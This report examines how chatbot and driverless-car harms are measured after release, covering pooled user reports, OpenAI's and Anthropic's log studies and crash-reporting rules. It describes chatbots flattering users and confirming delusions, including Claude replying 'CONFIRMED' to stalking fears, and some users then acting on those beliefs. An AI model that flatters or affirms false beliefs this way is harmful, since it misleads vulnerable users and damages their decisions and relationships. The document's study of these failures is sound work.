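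By the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI had added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch checks. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the mental health test than the model it replaced, according to its system card, and OpenAI released it anyway. That may have been reasonable for a slight decline, but it means a worse score doesn't automatically stop a launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model, released in September 2026, had to pass before most OpenAI staff could use it. OpenAI adopted these tests mainly because of the model's hacking abilities and capacity to act on its own, and it also tested how the model handles emotional reliance in teenagers.

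The commercial pressure that favored the April version remains. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that many users complained GPT-5 had lost the rapport they had built with GPT-4o. OpenAI soon brought the old model back for paying customers. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the company said 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

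### Pooling users' reports

OpenAI learned of the fault because users posted about it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was partly luck and that AI needs a dedicated system for finding such faults. It proposes a form of spontaneous reporting, which collects reports that users, doctors or others choose to send in.

In aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it, and whoever runs the scheme pools the reports over time to work out how the system behaves. Certain patterns then trigger action. A ChatGPT user might submit a transcript with a note about what went wrong. If the pooled reports revealed dangerous sycophancy in the newest model, OpenAI would roll it back and investigate why its tests had failed. The AI Incident Database also pools reports,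 but it collects news events about any AI system, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about any one system.

The closest existing model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Officials compare how often people report a problem after a particular vaccine with the problem's background rate. Drug regulators have formal statistical tests for this comparison, and an unusually high figure leads to further research. When doctors began to see myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccinations, the risk at first appeared to apply to everyone. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the elevated risk was in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that officials could have learned this sooner by breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start.

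Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards each complaint to the bank and requires it to respond. But they know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found troubling patterns in them. Collecting reports is apparently not enough unless someone is responsible for analyzing them together.

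The vaccine comparison fits the April update fairly well because the new version reached users on a known date. It fits slow harm less well because a vaccination is a distinct event and myocarditis is a diagnosis, whereas someone may talk to a chatbot every day for months, through several updates, and gradually lose touch with friends.

Dai and colleagues think that Twitter acted as a crude aggregator in April 2025. Likes and reposts made complaints about flattery more visible, which showed that many users had the same problem. But social media works well only for exposing faults that people want to post about. Flattery affected all kinds of users, and the screenshots were funny or alarming. A note-taking tool for doctors that makes errors in the notes of patients who take medicine on a schedule could be more dangerous, but hardly anyone would share an example.

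Dai and colleagues also compare the update with Reddit threads from around the same time about people who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. Many of these cases had gone on for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. They speculate that OpenAI was slower to act partly because Reddit posts and magazine stories present individual narratives, which are weaker evidence of a pattern. They admit that the problem was also harder to fix, since a rollback wouldn't solve it. Their remark that OpenAI has published no post addressing such cases is out of date. The company has released estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, though only after GPT-5 came out, months after the first reports.

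Who should run the scheme? Dai and colleagues consider three kinds of administrator:

| Administrator | Example | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that operates the system | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Knows the usage figures and update dates, and can change the system | Can ignore or hide what it finds |
| An organization that uses the system | A hospital, for its AI note-taker | Can press the supplier and change its own guidelines | Doesn't control the product and hears mainly from its own staff |
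| An outside body | A government agency or nonprofit, for a bank's lending algorithm | Can use publicity or legal action | Knows little beyond the reports, and may run out of money |

Outside groups have had some success. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm in response to the findings. FairFare, a project that pools rideshare drivers' pay data, directly affected legislation. Both projects chose in advance what to measure, so they are weaker evidence that open-ended reporting would find something unexpected.

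For a chatbot, an outside body would probably work best, since the company has too much reason to hide bad results. The outside body would need the company's usage figures to turn reports into rates.

### Who reports, and who doesn't

People who send in reports aren't a random sample of users, so a count of reports has the same weakness as a count of incidents. Comparing two versions of the same product partly corrects for this. If the same share of affected users report before and after an update, three times as many reports per million conversations means three times as much harm. But publicity changes that share, because people who have read about a fault go looking for it. Some of the posts in April 2025 came from users who had deliberately provoked ChatGPT into saying something outrageous.

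Comparisons between groups also need an assumption. In earlier work on lending, Dai and colleagues handled unequal reporting by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates could vary. If one group of loan applicants files three times as many complaints per person as another, and is at most twice as likely to report the same treatment, its rate of harm must be at least 1.5 times as high. If the group is actually three times as likely to report, the rates of harm may be the same. Reports are therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for estimating how common a harm is.

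Coordinated complaints are a more serious threat. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may try to game the system, for example by review bombing, in which a crowd floods a product with hostile ratings. ChatGPT's users have already organized on a large scale in favor of the more sycophantic model. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder, about 400 times the number of crisis cases that the Times found. These users were sincere, since they were losing something they valued, but a scheme that simply counted complaints would have produced the outcome they wanted.

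A better scheme would require a specific exchange and take into account how serious the harm was. It would also need a way to detect fabricated transcripts. OpenAI could check a transcript against its own logs, but an outside body would need the company's help.

The proposal works least well when users don't recognize the harm, and sycophancy tends to keep them from recognizing it. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and as long as he believed it, he had nothing to complain about. The people who emailed Altman in March 2025 were in effect sending individual reports, but of wonderful conversations. Altman asked staff to look into the emails. A form for reporting only bad experiences would have missed them, so a reporting scheme should treat some kinds of praise as a warning.

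Dai and colleagues would also let friends and relatives report harm, such as someone whose partner has been called a "chosen one" by a chatbot for two weeks. A relative can see that a person has changed, but often doesn't have the transcript. Relatives also can't see a harm that shows up only across a group, like the biased health scores. To find that kind of harm, someone has to search the records or compare groups of people, whether or not anyone has complained.

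## Counting distress in ChatGPT and Claude logs

A company that runs a chatbot can look for signs of harm without waiting for complaints, by searching its deployment log, the stored record of users' real conversations. This is called active surveillance. Such a search might have found the Toronto recruiter while he still believed in his formula. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each searched their logs and published the results.

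### OpenAI's estimates for a single week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI staff wrote detailed guides to what a worrying conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should respond, and asked outside mental health experts to review them. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

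| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

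These totals can grow even if the rates stay the same. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, the journalist Joseph Cox (2026) writes that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. At the same rate, 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania each week.

The weekly estimates also can't be converted into a yearly figure. If the same people showed suicidal signs every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%. If different people showed them each week, it would be 7.8%, or about 62 million people. The true figure must be between these, but OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find it.

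### No comparison group

These numbers describe the state users seem to be in, whatever ChatGPT did, so they don't count the people it harmed. If ChatGPT talks someone out of a suicide plan, that person still counts toward the 0.15%.

OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a product with this many users will have some who are in crisis. Showing that ChatGPT adds to the problem would require knowing the rate of symptoms among similar people who don't use it, and the log contains only users. Surveys are a poor substitute because they typically ask people directly about the past year, whereas OpenAI counts what people happen to type in a week.

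Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is different, since nobody can have it without using ChatGPT. Some attached users would have been just as lonely otherwise, so they aren't necessarily worse off, and the useful comparison is with the background rate of loneliness.

Chat logs don't record what happens to users afterward. OpenAI can see that someone wrote about a suicide plan on Tuesday and stopped writing on Wednesday, but not whether they recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

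A company could still use its log to test for causation by comparing versions of its model. Suppose OpenAI randomly assigned a million users to each of two versions and later found signs of mania in 700 people on one and 1,000 on the other. The relative risk would be about 1.4, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. OpenAI already runs A/B tests to see whether users like a version and come back, so it would mostly just need to measure signs of mania too. The test would show that one version is worse than the other, but not whether either is worse than no chatbot.

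### The reported improvements

OpenAI published the estimates alongside an update to GPT-5 that was meant to handle these conversations better. It measured the improvement in three ways:

| Type of conversation | Fall in replies that break OpenAI's guidelines, on real traffic | Compliant replies in hard automated tests, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
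|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

All three measures improved, which is encouraging. The automated tests deliberately use difficult cases, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The figures for real traffic would, but OpenAI gave only the relative fall in bad replies, as it did for sycophancy, so we don't know how many remain.

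The clinicians' results are less impressive. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that, on hard cases, the new model still gave about half to three-fifths as many undesired replies as GPT-4o. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were bad, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

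That agreement rate applies to judgments of whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. It does not measure how well anyone can tell from a chat whether a user is psychotic, so it cannot be used to check the 0.07% figure.

### When most alarms are false

Prevalence is the share of users or conversations that show some feature in a given period. When prevalence is very low, even an accurate detector can badly misestimate it.

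Suppose 0.07% of 800 million users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of these true cases (its sensitivity) and leaves 99.9% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 504,000 true cases and miss 56,000. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 799.4 million users, or about 799,000 people. Of the about 1.3 million users flagged, 39% would be true cases.

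The raw share of flagged users would be 0.163%, more than twice the true prevalence. A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct this:

true prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 0.1% here. So the true prevalence is (0.163% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which gives 0.07% again.

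The corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the true specificity were 99.95%, the same 1.3 million flags would imply a prevalence of about 0.126%, or a million people. If it were 99.85%, they would imply about 0.014%, or 115,000 people. An error of ten percentage points in the sensitivity would move the estimate only to between 0.063% and 0.079%.

Measuring specificity this precisely is hard. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a hundredth of a percentage point would require checking about 380,000 users without symptoms. Reading the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users takes much less work. If 39% turn out to be true cases, give or take 3 points, the company can multiply the number of flags by 39% and divide by the sensitivity to get an estimate of 560,000 people, accurate to within about 8%. The company still has to know the sensitivity,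 which is difficult to check because only about one in 14,000 unflagged users is a missed case.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, and warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. But in its announcement it doesn't give error rates or say whether it corrected the 0.07% for errors. If it didn't, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users could have produced that figure even if nobody had any symptoms. Some users surely did have symptoms, but the possibility of such errors makes 560,000 only a rough estimate.

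A detector can also be good enough for estimating a total but much too unreliable for acting on individual cases. If OpenAI sent help to everyone flagged in the example, 61% of those people would not have the symptoms.

### What Anthropic's study looked for

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The study looks at what the chatbot and the user did together, whereas OpenAI's estimates concern the user's condition.

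It counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment when they don't hold that view, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

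A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's. A doctor could disempower a patient because the doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness, but a good doctor doesn't do so.

They rated the potential on a four-point scale from none to severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is role-play. They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

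### Reading 1.5 million chats without reading them

The study used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without showing them to researchers. The sample was 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims, which left 110,233 conversations.

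A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the user had actually been affected. It wrote a short description of the relevant behavior. Software turned each description into a list of numbers, placing similar descriptions close together so they could be grouped. Finally, a language model summarized each group, using illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotes.

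The researchers read only these summaries. In one group, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges, sometimes more.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which Opus flagged in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts severe potential to distort value judgments at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential to distort actions at about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

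The 0.076% is a share of conversations in which Claude may have misled someone, while OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users who may be ill, so their similarity is a coincidence. Even converting conversations into users requires knowing how the bad conversations are spread across users. If everyone has ten conversations a week, 1 in 1,300 conversations could mean 1 in 1,300 users if all ten of an affected user's conversations are bad, or 1 in 130 if nobody has more than one.

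The average also hides large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. If coding grew to 70% of use, the overall rate would roughly halve even if the rate for conversations about relationships stayed the same.

### How far to trust the ratings

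To validate Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also tested the screening step on 5,000 other conversations. It wrongly discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

This is more validation than OpenAI published, but it is weak evidence for a rate as low as 1 in 1,300. That rate is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screen. If Opus mistakenly rated 1% of the other screened conversations as severe, those errors could account for nearly all of the 1,140. A test on 50 conversations can't rule that out, because even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to 6%.

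The summaries are somewhat reassuring because they describe recognizable delusions in detail. But a language model wrote them, and Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that they weren't always faithful to the transcripts. The researchers warn readers not to treat the reported rates as precise.

### From potential to actual harm

Signs of actual effects were rarer. Opus found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and that they had acted against their values in 0.018% (roughly 270). About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, about ten times as many as showed signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs.

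Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements based on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and some of them wrote "It wasn't me."

Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. That is plausible, and most of the users who adopted false beliefs showed no regret. But the researchers checked this part of the detector on only a handful of real examples, so false positives could instead make the rates too high. The rates are also inferred from what people typed, and nobody contacted the users to find out what had happened.

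Anthropic stresses that users ask for these replies. In its account, people hand over their judgment voluntarily, and Claude complies when it could redirect them. This is a fair account of someone who wants help with a difficult text message, but it is less convincing for someone with a persecution delusion, whose judgment has failed. In either case, Anthropic now knows that some users will ask, and it decides how to train Claude to answer.

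### The rise over time, and why users didn't object

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, but it keeps conversations that users have rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of these rated conversations to look further back.

In this sample, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about them may have made up less of the feedback. A shift toward riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, since the rates also rose within those topics.

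People who rate conversations aren't typical either. The screening step kept about 22% of a sample of rated conversations, but only 7% of ordinary ones. So the rise is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence that Claude became more dangerous.

The finding about users' ratings is more solid. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to regret something they had done, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. This comparison doesn't depend on knowing the exact prevalence, and random errors by the detector would tend to shrink the gap, not create it. OpenAI saw the same pattern in April 2025, when users in its A/B test liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

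Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, a reward signal learned from people's choices, to pick the best ones. On these prompts, its picks were about as disempowering as the replies in general, so the preference model neither helped nor made things much worse.

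### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to count, which weeks to examine and whether to publish. Anthropic also used one of its own models, Claude Opus 4.5, to grade Claude's conversations. Opus 4.5 had handled about one in eight of the conversations in the period studied, so in those cases it was grading its own work. Anthropic instructed it to rely on its own judgment of what experts believe. If the grader and the model it is grading make the same factual error, the study won't detect it.

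Self-measurement still has some value. Anthropic published a rising trend and an awkward finding about its users' preferences, though neither helps it sell Claude. *Who's in Charge?* also appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, so other researchers have scrutinized it. However, reviewers can check a paper's reasoning but not the private conversations behind it.

Changing a definition can make a trend disappear, even when the company doesn't intend to mislead anyone. OpenAI warns that its measurements will keep evolving and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. If the share of users with signs of mania fell from 0.07% to 0.05% after OpenAI changed its definition, nobody outside the company could tell whether ChatGPT's users were doing better. OpenAI could solve this by applying the old and new definitions to the same week of logs and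 publishing both results, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from the definition.

### A single chat is a small part of the story

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to examining one conversation at a time, so they would miss a user's gradual isolation over months of chats. Small distortions can also compound, since a person who ends a friendship because of bad advice has fewer people to turn to the next time. OpenAI's weekly figures have much the same weakness because they don't show how any one user changes from week to week.

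Anthropic says its safeguards, too, work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that even within one conversation, three freely downloadable models gave fewer safe replies the longer a simulated user pressed them for harmful information.

Anthropic suggests studying patterns across each user's conversations. That would probably detect more harm, but the company would have to keep conversations longer and link those from the same person.

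### The privacy cost of looking

People tell chatbots things they might not tell anyone else. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had discussed their health.

In September 2026, Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to reduce the sycophancy that had caused so much trouble in 2025. The contractors don't see usernames, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI filters out personal information first, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who have opted in.

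Two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI that same week. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that they allege the company misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent. In an earlier privacy case, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms that said it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

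European law may be stricter. Constantin points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On this view, OpenAI must tell users about the contractors even if the contractors can't see usernames.

A complaint about a company reading its users' chats suits a class action better than psychological injuries do, because the practice may have affected millions of people in much the same way. The company could therefore face a larger collective claim for reading the chats than for the harm it would have found in them, which gives it a reason not to look for that harm.

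The suit is about human review, which is more intrusive than automated counting. But researchers have to check an automated detector, and in the earlier example that meant reading the conversations of 1,000 flagged users, most of whom had no symptoms. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by checking their detector on conversations that users had chosen to submit with a rating. That respected users' privacy, but the sample was unusual. Counting users rather than conversations adds another risk, because the company has to link a label such as "possible psychosis" to an account, at least temporarily. A hacker could steal these labels, and a court could order the company to hand them over.

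### Letting outsiders check

Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave Claude so that others can measure other chatbots the same way. Comparing companies also requires a representative sample of conversations, and outsiders usually have only what has become public. One researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had set to share and Google had indexed, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. People choose which chats to share, so such a collection can't be used to estimate prevalence. Many of these users had also exposed private matters by accident.

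It would be better to run the detector inside the company's own systems. An auditor could choose the definition of distress, have the company run the detector on a random week of logs, and take away only the totals. Rerunning the same detector every few months would show whether a rise was real. To measure the error rate, the auditor would still have to read some flagged conversations, preferably from users who had agreed to this in advance. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, but that seems tolerable when the alternative is no independent check.

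Logs alone still won't show what happened to people afterward. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, studies that cover many sessions, and randomized trials. Researchers could recruit volunteers who share their full chat histories and answer regular questions about their lives. This should work for fairly common harms that build up slowly, such as dependence. It would work badly for rare crises, because a panel of 10,000 people would include only about seven with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To study rare crises, researchers would probably have to link chat logs to hospital and death records. Users who object to contractors reading their chats may object even more to this.

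## Driverless cars: the single crash and the rate per mile

Police have long recorded crashes among human drivers, and governments have long estimated how many miles people drive. Dividing crashes by miles gives a background rate, which chatbot companies lack the figures to calculate for their own products. Regulators and companies can therefore judge driverless cars by single crashes or by crashes per mile, and the two methods sometimes lead to different conclusions.

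### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names, currently 106 carmakers, technology suppliers and fleet operators.

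The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under certain conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human remains responsible. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began, so the company's duty still applies if the software handed control back at the last moment.

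| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only lesser property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report |

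The deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash. Late or untruthful reports can cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and had to report every crash of a driverless car, however trivial. NHTSA changed the one-day deadline because it kept companies' staff on call through weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days (*Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*). In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency expects about 9,600 reports a year.

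Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, supports the order but objects that a company has to report only crashes it has notice of. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called a month afterward. Ford's system for collecting data from its cars wasn't designed to send crash data. NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, including the press, but this helps little if nobody tells the company. Consumer Reports also wants NHTSA to stop letting companies black out parts of their crash descriptions.

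The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. NHTSA says the order provides early warning of defects and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency also says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It therefore has crash counts for every company but can calculate crash rates only for companies that it investigates or that volunteer their mileage.

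### One pedestrian in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown officials video of the first impact but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Cruise's early reports under the federal order left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The pedestrian reportedly settled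 with Cruise for between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A single crash is weak evidence about a crash rate. Cruise said it had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which would be about two crashes over that distance.

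The evidence on less serious crashes was worse for Cruise. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared companies' crash reports with their mileage in San Francisco. Cruise had roughly 60 crashes per million driverless miles, well above the rate for human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's rate was below the human one. Driverless companies had to report even slight contact, so the comparison with humans may be unfair to Cruise, but Waymo reported under the same rules.

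California could justify a suspension without those rates. The dragging exposed a specific software fault, and the dispute over the video raised doubts about whether Cruise would disclose the next fault. Those doubts would matter even if Cruise's crash rate had been excellent, since the rate depends on what the company reports.

### A pattern across 956 crashes

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot also began with individual crashes. It opened in August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles or drove into emergency scenes, and it grew to a review of 956 crashes. About half were irrelevant or had too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

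Each of these crashes looked like one driver's inattention, but together they pointed to a fault in Autopilot's design, which did too little to keep drivers watching the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update that added stronger warnings, though it didn't accept NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA opened a second inquiry four months later, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

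NHTSA was looking for a common cause, so it didn't have to know how many miles people had driven on Autopilot. Without that mileage, its review couldn't show whether Autopilot made crashes more or less frequent. Tesla has long reported that its cars go much farther between crashes on Autopilot than the average American car does, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. NHTSA also found that Tesla's automatic crash data came mainly from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, which are a small minority of the crashes that police record.

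Much smaller patterns can be enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, NHTSA began examining the driverless-car developer Avride after 16 crashes, only one of which caused an injury, a minor one. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to stop for slow ones. Avride answered that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. That may be true, but in August it recalled all 223 affected vehicles because their software could change lanes without yielding. In September, NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai, whose openpilot software adds driver assistance to ordinary cars, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

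Some dangerous behavior never produces a crash report. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told driverless-car companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in the robotaxi's injury rate because the robotaxi didn't hit anyone.

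### Waymo's injury rate

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The last two columns below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate |
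|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Three serious crashes is a small number and could partly reflect luck, but even if the expected number were nearly nine, the rate would still be 85% below the benchmark.

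One choice in setting the human benchmark is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's fleet record counts crashed vehicles, so Waymo compares it with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, that rate is 3.3 per million miles, while the rate of crashes is 1.9. Using the crash rate as the benchmark would make a fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

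Location matters even more, since the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses local figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

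Waymo's results have been consistent as its mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on the types of crashes driverless cars have, reports that Waymo's first peer-reviewed comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites covers 56.7 million miles and found that collisions between vehicles at intersections had the largest reduction.

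Waymo's choice of methods could have biased the results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took 1,692 reports filed under NHTSA's order, removed duplicates to leave 977 incidents, and read the description of each. After excluding those that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation on, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which an ordinary car doesn't have. Only 22% of the crashes met or might have met this standard. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

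The results varied by city. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of the difference may come from inconsistency in which human crashes the police record. Even when mileage is known, the comparison depends on what counts as a crash. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, though on a small sample.

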